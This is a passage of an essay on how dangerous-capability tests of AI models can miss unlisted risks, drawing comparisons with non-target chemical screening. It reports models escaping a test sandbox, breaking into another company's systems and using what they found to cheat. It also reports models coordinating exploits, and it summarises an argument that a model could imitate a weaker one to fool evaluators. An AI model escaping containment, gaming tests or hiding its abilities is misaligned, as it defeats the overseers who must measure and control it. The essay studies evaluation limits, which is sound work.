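# Finding dangerous AI capabilities that no one thought to test for

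## What fixed tests of dangerous capabilities can and cannot show

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause or enable severe harm, such as breaking into protected computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model, and government institutes and outside research groups run their own. The tests exist because nobody programs a large language model's abilities one by one. The model learns them from huge quantities of text and code, and its developers find out what it can do largely by trying it out. In most of this testing, people list the dangers that matter in advance and then check for those. It is harder to say whether testers can also find dangers that nobody listed, and the answer depends partly on what the list-based tests can establish.

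*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill is therefore not dangerous by itself. A model that can explain uranium enrichment does little for a lone novice, who still has no centrifuges, but it might do more for a state that already has the plant and the staff.

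### From a threat to a score

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm with the model's help, and at which step the help would matter. They then write tasks or questions that stand in for that step, since they can't have anyone carry out the real thing. Next they try to get the model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation, using better prompts, software tools, more computing time and sometimes extra training. Finally they compare the score with a threshold fixed in advance. The conclusion is only as reliable as the least reliable of these steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes the whole process for cyberattacks.

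Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), is a current example. The company uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, the model significantly helps people with a basic technical education make and use a known kind of weapon. In CB-2, it replaces the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. Experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, and the company also ran a set of automated tasks. Refusing to answer lowers a model's score even if it has the capability being tested, so the company ran several of the tests on an earlier version without the safeguards.

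Anthropic had set the mark for a set of virology questions with images at 0.221, the average score of human experts, and the model scored 0.58. On two long virology tasks, the mark was 0.80 and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold and treats it as though it does. It also concluded, with some stated uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2. Unlike the CB-1 finding, this one rests mostly on things the model failed to do, since the experts saw weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

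The best-known early test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy set, or WMDP. Hazardous knowledge is information a model holds that could help someone cause severe harm, whether or not anyone has asked for it. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had specialists draw up threat models in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, then write multiple-choice questions based on the kinds of questions an attacker would encounter. The team could not publish the most dangerous facts, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms part of them. One version of the paper counts 4,157 questions, while *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) gives 3,668.

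According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to put the facts together in the right order. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, still uses the 408 chemistry questions, expressly as a measure of knowledge and not of operational ability. But only a low score is reassuring, and capable models no longer get low scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores between 78% and 86% for four open models on the biology questions, where blind guessing would give 25%.

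### Capability, knowledge and propensity

A model's knowledge, abilities and tendencies are separate matters. In the early and influential paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues asked developers to test separately for dangerous capabilities and for propensity, the tendency to use those capabilities to cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that showing a system can complete a task gives little information about when it will attempt it.

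Knowledge also does not guarantee practical ability. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that access to models had no significant effect on whether people completed the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

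*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured twelve commercial models' hazardous knowledge in chemistry and biology, their resistance to persistent pressure to misbehave, and how usable their harmful content was when they did comply. The correlations between these measures were only about 0.33 to 0.56, though with twelve models these figures are rough. Models with similar knowledge differed a great deal in resistance, and the most resistant models did not produce less usable content once they complied. A refusal is therefore evidence about a model's propensity and safeguards, but very weak evidence about its hazardous knowledge.

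### Three ways a danger can be unanticipated

Fixed tests may miss a danger because nobody listed that kind of danger, so no task for it exists. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model that has also trained on genetic data and spots biological threats that humans miss. The paper gives no real case.

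A danger already on the list may also turn out to be stronger than expected. Companies have listed cyberattacks for years. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", its top threshold for cyber skills. It had placed earlier models no higher than the level below. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, which suggests that it was not quite ready for the result. In September, OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

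A danger can also be on the list but arise in an unexpected way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, which draws on OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, but the usual threat model assumes a human attacker who wants something hacked, and here there was none. The incident may not have been entirely unexpected, because CSIS also describes warning signs from weeks earlier, when models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat.

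Fixed tests work quite well when a listed danger is stronger than expected, provided the tasks are hard enough to register the increase. The Astra case is a rough example of success. Fixed tests can also measure the skill behind an unexpected route to harm but still miss the route itself. They detect an unlisted kind of danger only by luck.

Whether a capability counts as listed depends on how broad the list's entries are. The table of dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues drew up in 2023 has nine entries, and the one on weapons includes scientific discoveries that unlock novel weapons. In a sense, that entry covers weapons nobody has thought of. But nobody can write a test task for those weapons, so listing them doesn't help detect whether a model could develop them. In practice, having a threat model specific enough to write tasks from matters more than having an entry on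 the list.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

*AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, gives the example of a tester who runs a hundred tests to show that a model is incapable of lying. A single lie would show that the model can lie, but if it never lies, the tester has learnt for certain only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. Successes can also mislead, because the answers may have been in the training data, and a blind guess on a four-option question is right one time in four. But a genuine success shows that the model has the ability, at least for that task, while a failure shows only that this test, with this elicitation, did not bring the ability out.

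Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. To conclude from a failure that a model lacks an ability, the evaluator would have to know that the elicitation was as good as it could be, and there is no principled way to tell. Their main evidence comes from a test called CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of memory flaw. When a Google team built different software around the same model in Project Naptime, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts.

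The 5% was a correct measurement of the model in a particular set-up, not of the model alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim which leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that companies publish their results as lower bounds, along with the elicitation conditions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for roughly as much elicitation effort as a motivated bad actor would make, but notes that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear place to stop.

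The AI research community can fail for a long time to elicit capabilities that a model already has. Shevlane and colleagues call this a capability overhang. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had been around for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to reason step by step, with no change to the model itself. The example is slightly weaker evidence about unlisted dangers than it seems, because the improvement was on tasks that researchers could already score. It is closer to a case of a listed ability turning out stronger than expected.

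In October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) described it as a commonplace of the field that test results give only a lower bound on a model's abilities. The usual explanation is that evaluators put too little effort into drawing those abilities out. Mahran adds a limit that comes from the evaluator's own perception. Suppose a model can tell apart everything its evaluator can, and perhaps more. If it knows how the evaluator perceives things, it can work out which inputs look identical to the evaluator and answer exactly as a weaker model would. Behaviour alone cannot reveal a perfect imitation, so anyone who argues only from behaviour that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. The proof shows that such imitation is possible in principle, but leaves open whether any actual model could compute it. Ordinary under-elicitation can occur even when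 a model hides nothing.

### What a failed test is still worth

Still, if skilled people try hard to get a model's help with a known kind of attack and fail, that is some reason to worry a little less. Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this for misuse by humans, where evaluators only need to be better than attackers at finding what the model can do, even if they miss its full capabilities. Evaluators may also have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. But in practice Barnett and Thiergart think it "extremely likely" that current evaluations overlook important threats or elicit too little of what models can do. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets a similar condition for the standard argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The people who play the attackers must be about as good as real users, and as the AI systems themselves,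 at thinking up harmful strategies.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the value of a failure exact. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one complete run of a test procedure draws out the harm if the model is dangerous, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so if the model's risk is acceptable. After $n$ independent runs that find nothing,

$$\text{new odds of danger} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

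With Kaur's illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.1, a single run that finds nothing divides the odds by nine, so a tester who began at even odds should now put the danger at 10%. With 0.9 and 0.85 the same tester only gets down to 40%. The procedure is just as good at drawing harm out of a dangerous model, but it draws nearly as much out of an acceptable one, so its failure means little. (How the number of tests limits what a clean result can show is a statistical question of its own.)

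Testers have to measure $q_1$, and Kaur points out that they need a positive control to do so, meaning a reference model known to have the ability. Laboratories often build such models, but almost none report how often their procedure detects the ability in them. If they published that number, the reply to the lower-bound argument would be a good one for listed dangers.

It does not carry over to an unlisted danger. Nobody can build the positive control without knowing which ability to put into it. And if no task touches the danger, the procedure will elicit it no more often from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. Then $q_1$ equals $q_0$, the fraction is 1, and the odds stay the same however many runs are done. Extra training to bring out hidden skills has the same problem because, as Barnett and Thiergart remark, nobody can train on examples they don't have. Testers who explore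 freely might find something by chance, so for them $q_1$ is probably above zero, but they cannot tell by how much.

A model that does badly on every test of listed dangers is probably weak at unlisted ones too. This inference may have provided most of the real reassurance about the models of a few years ago, but it doesn't apply to a model that scores more than twice the expert average in virology.

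*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists. It defines the untested capabilities as all the relevant ones minus those that someone has assessed. Nobody can work out what remains, because nobody has a full list of the relevant capabilities. CFG compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who were never told how many eggs there are, and who leave the eggs they miss for users to find.

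## How chemists look for compounds they did not expect

Chemists who test water and food also cannot list everything they should look for. *NORMAN guidance on suspect and non-target screening in environmental monitoring* (Hollender, Schymanski and colleagues, 2023) cites a global inventory of more than 350,000 chemicals and substances, while current monitoring can detect perhaps tens to hundreds. Since the early 1970s, some chemists have also searched samples for compounds no one had named in advance. They now have agreed terms for the different kinds of search, shared lists of suspected compounds, and a scale for how certain an identification is. Water samples differ from AI models in important ways, but chemists have had half a century to learn where such searches fail.

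### A test that measured only nitrogen

Food laboratories have long estimated protein by the Kjeldahl method, which breaks a sample down chemically and measures the nitrogen in it. Protein is about 16% nitrogen, so the laboratory multiplies the result by about 6.25. The method does not distinguish nitrogen in protein from nitrogen in other compounds. Melamine, a cheap industrial chemical used in hard plastics, is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so a gram of it counts as roughly four grams of protein. Whole milk is only a little over 3% protein, and a gram of melamine stirred into a litre of watered-down milk raises the apparent protein content by about 0.4 percentage points.

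In March 2007, pet food companies in North America began recalling their products after cats and dogs died of kidney failure. A laboratory in New York State first reported finding a rat poison, aminopterin. A week later the US Food and Drug Administration, which had not found aminopterin, reported melamine in the pet food and in wheat gluten imported from China. In September 2008, melamine turned up in Chinese infant formula. Suppliers had watered down milk and added melamine to restore its protein reading. By the end of November, China's health ministry had counted about 294,000 sick infants and six deaths that the formula might have caused.

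Melamine was a well-known compound. Any well-equipped laboratory could have bought a pure sample and tested for it, and after 2007 food inspectors had good reason to know that people were passing it off as protein. But the routine test for milk still measured only nitrogen. A danger can therefore be on one list of things to test for but missing from another, where the omission does more harm. The suppliers also knew what the test measured and chose a substance that would pass. A chemist looking for pollutants in a river doesn't usually face an opponent like that, but the evaluator in Mahran's argument does, because the model has information about what the evaluator can perceive.

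### What the instrument records

The Kjeldahl method breaks compounds down before it measures anything, so a chemist can't use it to tell them apart. To notice an unexpected compound, a chemist has to separate the compounds in a sample, and the usual technique for water samples does this in two stages.

The first stage is chromatography. A pump pushes the sample through a narrow column packed with fine material, and molecules that cling more strongly to the material take longer to come out. In the second stage, a mass spectrometer gives the molecules an electric charge as they emerge and measures their mass (strictly, mass divided by charge). Chemists call a signal at a particular mass and time a feature.

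A high-resolution instrument measures mass to at least three decimal places, so it can distinguish compounds that an ordinary instrument can't. ITRC, a coalition of US state environmental regulators, gives the example of four common compounds, including urea and acetic acid, that all have a mass of 60 to the nearest whole number. A reading of 60.0687 fits only one of them, ethylenediamine. The high-resolution instrument can also break molecules up and measure the fragments, which gives a pattern that is often characteristic of the structure.

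River water contains traces of medicines, pesticides, plastics and the compounds these turn into, along with much natural material. One compound can also produce several signals, because some of its molecules contain heavier forms of an atom or pick up an extra atom during analysis. The person who fills the bottle can also add signals. Hollender and colleagues warn that insect repellent may be half DEET, which water samples typically contain at concentrations a million to a billion times lower, so the slightest contact contaminates a sample. *Prioritizing Non-Target Screening in LC–HRMS Environmental Sample Analysis* (Acevedo, 2025) reports that thousands of signals per sample remain after software groups related ones and removes unreliable ones.

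A single run records every compound the method can detect, whether or not anyone was looking for it. Behavioural tests of a language model have no equivalent, because a response shows only what the model did with that prompt. *Non-target screening in water analysis* (Vosough, Schmidt and Renner, 2024) describes how laboratories store the full data from a run and search them again years later, without remeasuring the sample. If someone discovers a new pollutant, chemists can check whether it was already in the old samples.

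### Target, suspect and non-target screening

*Bridging the gap between regulatory agencies and academic research* (Celma, Rehnstam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of search by what the chemist starts with.

In target screening, the chemist has a short list of compounds and a pure reference sample of each. The chemist runs each reference through the instrument to see when the compound leaves the column and how it breaks up, then looks for the same behaviour in the water. This is the most reliable kind of search, and it often gives a concentration. It is usually the most sensitive too, because the laboratory can tune every step to a few compounds. It misses any compound that is not on the list, even one present in large amounts.

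Suspect screening uses a longer list and no pure references. The chemist calculates the exact mass of each listed compound from its formula and checks whether any signal matches. Because many compounds share a formula, the chemist then compares other evidence, such as the fragments or the time in the column, with what the suspected compound should produce. Laboratories can look for thousands of compounds this way, including ones that are too expensive to buy or not for sale, but only if someone has put them on the list.

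Laboratories share much of the work on these lists. NORMAN, a network of laboratories and research centres that study emerging pollutants, runs a public exchange that now offers 134 suspect lists. Some are narrow, such as a Dutch drinking-water list with 159 entries, and others are broad, such as a German database of 11,289 substances relevant to water. The network also merges them into one list, *S0* (2025), which has more than 100,000 structures. *Large-scale generation of in silico based spectral libraries* counts 120,514 unique compounds in the 2024 version, though about 6% of them still lacked a usable computer-readable structure after the researchers had searched other sources.

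A longer list covers more of the compounds that might be present, but it also gives each signal more chances to match one by accident, so even a complete list, if one could be written, would not solve the problem. Vosough and colleagues compare finding the right compound in a huge database to finding a needle in a haystack, and they see some promise in smaller databases that keep only the most relevant compounds.

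In non-target screening, the chemist starts with the measured signals, sets aside the unreliable ones, and chooses which of the rest to investigate. The chemist then works out a formula from the exact mass, proposes structures that would explain the fragments, and, if possible, obtains a pure reference to check the answer. This search can find a compound that is on no list, but not one that the method fails to extract from the water, separate or charge. For example, generic methods usually handle the common weedkiller glyphosate badly.

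The results can also be disappointing in practice. Celma and colleagues report on a 2024 workshop in Sweden for researchers and the authorities who commission their work. Several of the authorities had paid for suspect or non-target studies and found that researchers could often name only long-known pollutants with enough certainty to be useful. Participants also discussed the meaning of "not detected", which may be that a substance is absent above some concentration, or only that the method could not have detected it. A similar doubt arises when an AI model fails a test, but a chemist can often settle the matter by adding a known amount of the substance to the sample and checking whether the method detects it. Like the positive controls that Kaur asks for in AI testing, this check works only for something someone has thought of.

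### Which signals to identify first

Identifying one unknown compound can take months, so chemists don't work through thousands of signals in order. In a tutorial, researchers at the University of Copenhagen and their co-authors describe seven ways to choose among them. A short overview of the tutorial appeared in May 2025 as LCGC Supplements' *HPLC 2025 Preview* and again in March 2026 as LCGC International's *Prioritization Strategies in Non-Target Screening of Environmental Samples by Chromatography*. The overview states limits only for the first two strategies in the table below. The other entries in the last column follow from what each strategy keeps.

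| Strategy | What it keeps or ranks first | What it would wrongly discard |
|---|---|---|
| Target and suspect screening | Signals that match a database of known or suspected pollutants | Any compound missing from the database |
| Data quality filtering | Signals that recur in repeat measurements, have a clean shape and are absent from blanks (pure water taken through the same steps) | Faint or irregular signals from real compounds, and pollutants that also contaminate the laboratory |
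| Chemistry-driven | Signals with the marks of a chosen class, such as compounds containing fluorine or chlorine | Harmful compounds of any other class |
| Process-driven | Signals that follow a pattern in place or time, such as surviving a treatment plant or rising after rain | Compounds whose levels do not follow the chosen pattern |
| Effect-directed | Signals from the part of the sample that harms a test organism or cells | Compounds that act too slowly for the test, or that the chosen organism tolerates |
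| Prediction-based | Signals with a high predicted concentration relative to the predicted safe level | Compounds whose toxicity or amount the model underestimates |
| Pixel- or tile-based | Regions of the raw data that differ most between samples, before software picks out single signals | Compounds in regions that look much the same in every sample |

LCGC International recommends combining several strategies and gives an invented example. Database matching flags 300 suspect compounds. Checks on data quality and chemistry reduce them to 100, and 20 of those get through a treatment plant largely intact. Ten of the 20 are in a part of the sample that proves toxic, and predicted risk narrows those ten to five.

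This produces a list short enough to work on, but a compound has to pass every step to get onto it. If each of five filters wrongly removed one in ten important compounds, independently of the others, about 41% of the important compounds would be lost. The order of the steps also matters. In this example the first step matches compounds against a database, so the remaining steps rank suspects and can't discover a compound that wasn't already listed. The same seven strategies would give a real non-target search if the chemist used the database only to set aside what it explains. A laboratory that says it did non-target screening might have done either kind of search.

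### Working back from dead salmon

Effect-directed analysis differs from the other strategies in that it starts with harm. The chemist takes a sample that is known to be toxic, splits it into parts, called fractions, and tests each one on living organisms or cells. The chemist then discards the harmless fractions, splits the toxic one again by a different chemical property, and repeats the process until few compounds remain. Nobody needs to guess beforehand what kind of compound it is. (A newer statistical version skips the physical splitting and looks for signals that rise and fall with toxicity across many samples.)

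The best-known success concerns coho salmon on the west coast of North America. Adult coho return from the sea to spawn in streams, and in urban areas many died within hours of heavy rain. *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon* dates the first systematic records to the 1990s and puts yearly losses in the worst-affected streams at over 90%. According to Kolodziej, Tian and colleagues (2021), researchers had ruled out disease, metals, pesticides and other common causes. Chum salmon in the same water were unharmed.

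By 2018 part of the team had compared the signals in deadly stream water, road runoff and various materials from vehicles, and found that the closest match was water in which tyre particles had soaked. In a direct test of such water, all 16 coho died and all 16 chum survived. The team still had to find out what in the tyres was killing the coho.

The team soaked particles from nine tyres in water and exposed 135 young coho to it during the study. Of these, 98.5% died, while none of the 125 fish in clean control water did. The water was just as toxic after the team heated it, filtered out the particles, or removed metals and charged molecules. These checks excluded whole classes of compounds before anyone tried to identify individual ones, though more than 2,000 signals remained.

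After several rounds of separation, one fraction still killed fish. The instrument detected about 225 signals in this fraction when it gave molecules a positive charge and about 70 when it gave them a negative one. The team then tried suspect screening, using a list of 258 tyre rubber compounds and NORMAN's merged list, which had about 30,000 entries at the time. According to ITRC, this identified eleven compounds, none of which killed the fish. This was a fair test of the lists because the fraction certainly contained the toxic compound, but they failed to identify it.

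The team then split the mixture further by running it through three columns with different packings, so that compounds that travelled together in one would separate in another, and tested all the fractions on fish again. Each column yielded one lethal fraction with 200 to 250 signals in positive mode. Only four of these signals appeared in all three lethal fractions, as did three signals in negative mode. One compound's signal was ten times as strong as the rest. Its mass was 298.1681, which gave the formula C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂.

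The team searched the literature on tyre rubber and used software to compare the compound's fragments with two very large chemical databases, but still could not identify it. They then guessed that a tyre ingredient had turned into the compound. They kept the numbers of carbon and nitrogen atoms fixed, let the numbers of other atoms vary, and found a match in a US government report on recycled tyre rubber. The match was 6PPD (C₁₈H₂₄N₂), which manufacturers add to tyres to protect the rubber from ozone. When the team exposed 6PPD to ozone in the laboratory, one of the products was the compound from the deadly fraction. They named this compound 6PPD-quinone.

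*A ubiquitous tire rubber-derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon* (Tian 2021) reports that 6PPD-quinone kills half the coho exposed to it at 0.8 micrograms per litre. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they went back to earlier samples. They found 6PPD-quinone above that concentration in all 18 samples of road runoff, and near or above it in six of seven creeks sampled while coho were dying.

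The lists had included 6PPD but not its product, 6PPD-quinone. Such lists mostly cover compounds that people make on purpose or have already found, and are less complete on what those compounds become after use. Kolodziej and colleagues remark that nobody should be surprised when a toxic compound designed to react has toxic products. A careful person might have added 6PPD-quinone to a suspect list from theory alone, but many reactive compounds have several products each, and this one probably would not have stood out.

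Other strategies would probably have missed it as well. 6PPD-quinone contains no fluorine or chlorine, so a filter for those classes would have removed it. A prediction based on the usual test animals might have ranked it low. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* points out that zebrafish and fathead minnows are at least a hundred times less sensitive to it than coho. Effect-directed analysis therefore depends heavily on the choice of test. If the team had used zebrafish, or even chum salmon, the deadly fraction could have looked harmless. They used coho because coho were dying, so the discovery depended on harm that people had been watching for about two decades.

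ITRC adds that the method worked well here because the compound kills quickly at low concentrations, whereas most environmental toxicants do slow, non-lethal damage. It would also have worked less well if the harm had required two compounds together, since splitting the sample could have separated them. Within those limits, a live fish can detect any compound that kills it quickly, including one nobody has heard of. There is no obvious equivalent for testing a language model, where a tester usually has to decide what counts as harm before measuring it.

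### From a mass to a confirmed structure

Reports of unexpected compounds used to be hard to compare because "identified" could mean anything from a plausible guess to proof. Most chemists in the field now use a scale of confidence that runs from level 1 (strongest) to level 5 (weakest), proposed in *Identifying small molecules via high resolution mass spectrometry* (Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues, 2014).

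At Level 5 the chemist has only an exact mass of interest, which was 298.1681 for the salmon compound. Level 4 requires a formula with no plausible alternative. ITRC keeps the compound at Level 5 even after the team had its formula, C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂, although that seems to meet the definition of Level 4.

A formula gives the number of each kind of atom but not their arrangement. At Level 3, the chemist has one or more tentative structures that fit the evidence. ITRC places 6PPD-quinone at this level after the ozone experiment. Level 2 means a probable structure. For Level 2a, the fragments match a spectrum in a reference library, which was impossible for 6PPD-quinone because no library contained it. For Level 2b, no library spectrum matches, but telltale fragments or other knowledge of the chemistry point to one structure. Computer predictions can help chemists choose between candidates, but *AI-Assisted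 Molecular Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* advises against raising the level on predicted values alone.

Level 1 requires a pure reference that leaves the column at the same time as the unknown and breaks up the same way in the same instrument. The team had made its own 6PPD-quinone, about 98% pure. It left the column within a hundredth of a minute of the compound in the tyre water, and nuclear magnetic resonance showed that the two structures were identical. ITRC does not rate this identification Level 1, because no commercial reference existed by the end of the study. Level 1 would still be a reasonable rating, and ITRC accepts that the magnetic resonance evidence justifies more confidence than the scale can express. The team had the structure right but had mismeasured the amounts. When a commercial reference became available, it repeated its toxicity tests and in 2022 lowered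 its estimate of the lethal concentration from 0.8 to about 0.095 micrograms per litre.

Few compounds get this far. Many identifications stay at Levels 2 to 4, which *Identification of Emerging Organic Pollutants in Aquatic Environments Under the Omics-Based Framework* calls a central limitation of current methods. *Identifying Food Packaging Migrants*, a review of chemicals that pass from packaging into food, reports that chemists often can't do better than Level 2 for substances nobody added deliberately, because no one sells a pure reference sample.

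The scale measures how well a chemist knows what a compound is, not how dangerous it is. When the team knew only the salmon compound's mass, the lowest level on the scale, they already had strong evidence that the fraction containing it killed fish. Celma and colleagues therefore match the level of confidence to the purpose. Low or medium confidence may be enough for an early warning, while an authority that wants to restrict a substance needs high confidence.

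## How chemists measure false identifications and coverage

A confidence level describes one identification, but a report from a non-target search may contain hundreds. Its reader also needs to know roughly how many are wrong and how much the search missed. Chemists can estimate the share of wrong identifications fairly well under some conditions. They learn about misses mostly from trials in which many laboratories search the same sample.

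### Why large searches produce chance matches

Software compares every signal in a sample with every entry in a list of compounds. With 2,000 signals and 100,000 compounds, that makes 200 million comparisons. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident, the search would return about 200 accidental matches. Real searches can return many more, because no instrument measures mass exactly and the software has to accept any entry within some margin of the reading. Matsuda, Shinbo and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of Metabolome Annotation Quality*, pointed out that these measurement errors bring wrong formulas into the results, and proposed a way to estimate how many there are.

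*Non-target screening with high-resolution mass spectrometry* (Schymanski, Singer and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a search of river water. One laboratory first found 1,598 matches between its signals and its suspect list. Stricter checks on mass and signal quality left 156. The laboratory then removed about half of those, mostly because the compound should have left the chromatography column at a different time, and reported 78. Nobody knows how many of the discarded matches were correct.

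Comparing fragments is a stricter test than comparing masses. Software scores how closely the fragments of an unknown compound resemble a spectrum in a reference library, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). By default, GNPS, a public platform for sharing spectra, accepts matches that score at least 0.7 and share at least six fragments. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the match is correct, and the same score can be reliable in one set of samples and unreliable in another.

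### Estimating the error rate with decoys

The false discovery rate is the share of reported identifications that are wrong. If a laboratory reports 200 compounds in a sample and 10 of them aren't in it, the rate is 5%. The laboratory doesn't know how many of its identifications are wrong, so it has to estimate the rate.

The target-decoy method does this with a second library of fake spectra, called decoys. ("Target" here means the real library, and has nothing to do with target screening.) The decoys should look like real spectra but belong to no compound in the sample. The chemist searches both libraries with the same signals and the same scoring. Every match to a decoy is an accident. If the decoys are good imitations, accidental matches to the real library should be about as common, so the chemist can count the first to estimate the second. For all matches above a score $s$,

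$$\text{false discovery rate}(s) \approx \frac{\text{decoy matches above } s}{\text{real-library matches above } s}.$$

Suppose 200 matches to the real library and 10 matches to decoys score above 0.7. The estimated false discovery rate is 10/200, or 5%. If that is too high, the chemist can raise the cut-off and report fewer compounds.

This simple ratio usually overestimates the share of false matches slightly. Any signal can match a decoy by accident, but a signal correctly matched in the real library can't also add a false match there. *Significance estimation for large scale metabolomics annotations by spectral matching* (Scheubert, Hufsky and colleagues, 2017) therefore multiplies the ratio by the share of best matches that would be wrong if there were no cut-off. If that share were 60%, the estimate in the example would fall from 5% to 3%.

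Protein researchers have used decoys routinely for years, because fake proteins are easy to make. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and reversing or shuffling the chain gives a plausible protein that is very unlikely to be in the sample. Most small molecules are not chains of standard parts, so this method doesn't work for them. A chemist who invented realistic molecules instead would have to make sure that none of them was in the sample and predict how each one breaks up. Scheubert and colleagues describe both tasks as extremely challenging.

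They avoided the problem by generating fake spectra directly, using three methods. The crudest method fills each decoy with fragments drawn at random from the whole library. A better one adds fragments that tend to occur together in real spectra. The third starts with a tree diagram of how a real molecule breaks into smaller pieces, moves the starting point elsewhere in the tree, and recalculates the masses of all the pieces.

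To test the estimates, Scheubert and colleagues searched with spectra of compounds they already knew, so they could count the actual errors. The crude decoys gave an estimate close to zero even when about 15% of the matches were wrong. The other two kinds of decoy gave fairly accurate estimates once the team had removed noise from the library spectra, as did a statistical method that uses no decoys. But all the methods tended to underestimate the error rate, and when the true rate was below 5%, the estimates were close to zero.

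The cause is a kind of error that decoys don't imitate. Many compounds have isomers, which contain the same atoms in a different arrangement and may break up almost identically. If the library contains an isomer of the compound in the water but not the compound itself, the wrong match gets a very high score, and few decoys score that high.

This matters because people want low error rates. The team applied its tree method to 70 public data sets at an estimated error rate of 1%. Estimates in that range run too low, so the true rate may have been a few percent. The comparison between data sets is still informative, and it shows that no single cut-off would have worked for all of them. GNPS's default settings were stricter than needed for 82% of the data sets and too lax for 13%. Setting the cut-off separately for each one raised the number of identifications by 139% on average, but the change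 ranged from a loss of 92% to a gain of 5,705%.

Later software has adopted these decoys. *DIAMetAlyzer allows automated false-discovery rate-controlled analysis for data-independent acquisition in metabolomics* describes a tool that builds its own decoys from the same trees, but this does not independently test the method. *Perspectives in computational mass spectrometry*, from December 2025, finds that error estimates for small molecules are still less mature than those for proteins, and that even protein researchers can invalidate their results with subtle mistakes in the method.

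A low false discovery rate also does not show what a search missed. A laboratory that correctly reports one compound has a rate of zero even if the sample contains a thousand others. To measure misses, chemists have to know what is in the sample, or at least compare what different searchers find in it.

### One river sample, nineteen laboratories

In September 2013, researchers pumped 1,000 litres of water from the Danube, on the Romanian-Bulgarian border, through resins that trap dissolved compounds. NORMAN, the network that shares suspect lists, sent dried portions of the extract to 26 institutes in 15 countries, each portion equivalent to 1.5 litres of river water. Each institute also received a blank and used its usual methods. Nineteen returned results, having spent between two days and six weeks on the work.

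Seventeen of them used liquid chromatography and together named 649 different compounds. They agreed on well-known compounds such as carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug that 15 of the 17 reported. But agreement was low overall, even for compounds that an institute had confirmed with a pure reference. Fifteen institutes reported 625 such results for 347 compounds, so on average fewer than two institutes confirmed each compound. Seven institutes used gas chromatography, which suits compounds that evaporate easily. Their results brought the total to 858 compounds, only 46 of which were found with both techniques.

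Schymanski and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the institutes' lists. Each institute found mainly what it was equipped to look for, and most identifications came from target or suspect screening. Two institutes were left with more than 6,000 unidentified signals each, and only a few institutes proposed names for compounds that weren't on any of their lists.

One of those proposals shows how a second laboratory can help. One institute tentatively identified a signal as mesitylene sulfonic acid. Another institute had recorded the same signal and happened to have a pure sample of that acid. The sample left the column at nearly the same time as the unknown compound but broke into different fragments, so the identification was wrong. The compound was probably a close relative of the acid.

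Other reports were also doubtful. One institute matched a signal to the combined mass of a dye and the acetate that comes with it in the bottle, although the two separate in water and the instrument could not have detected them together. Four institutes found caffeine in the blank as well as in the river water. Three institutes reported propazine, a weedkiller not approved in Europe. *“MS-Ready” structures for non-targeted high-resolution mass spectrometry screening studies* lists it as a compound that should not be there. Schymanski and colleagues are less sure it was an error, because propazine can occur as a by-product in related weedkillers.

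Nobody could settle the propazine question because nobody knew what was in the river. The trial could measure disagreement, but not the share of compounds missed or the false discovery rate. Its nearest check on misses was a comparison with 24 compounds that earlier surveys had found at the same place. Together, the institutes reported 22 of them, and the other two may no longer have been there. The participants asked for future trials to include samples with known compounds added.

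### Mixtures with known contents

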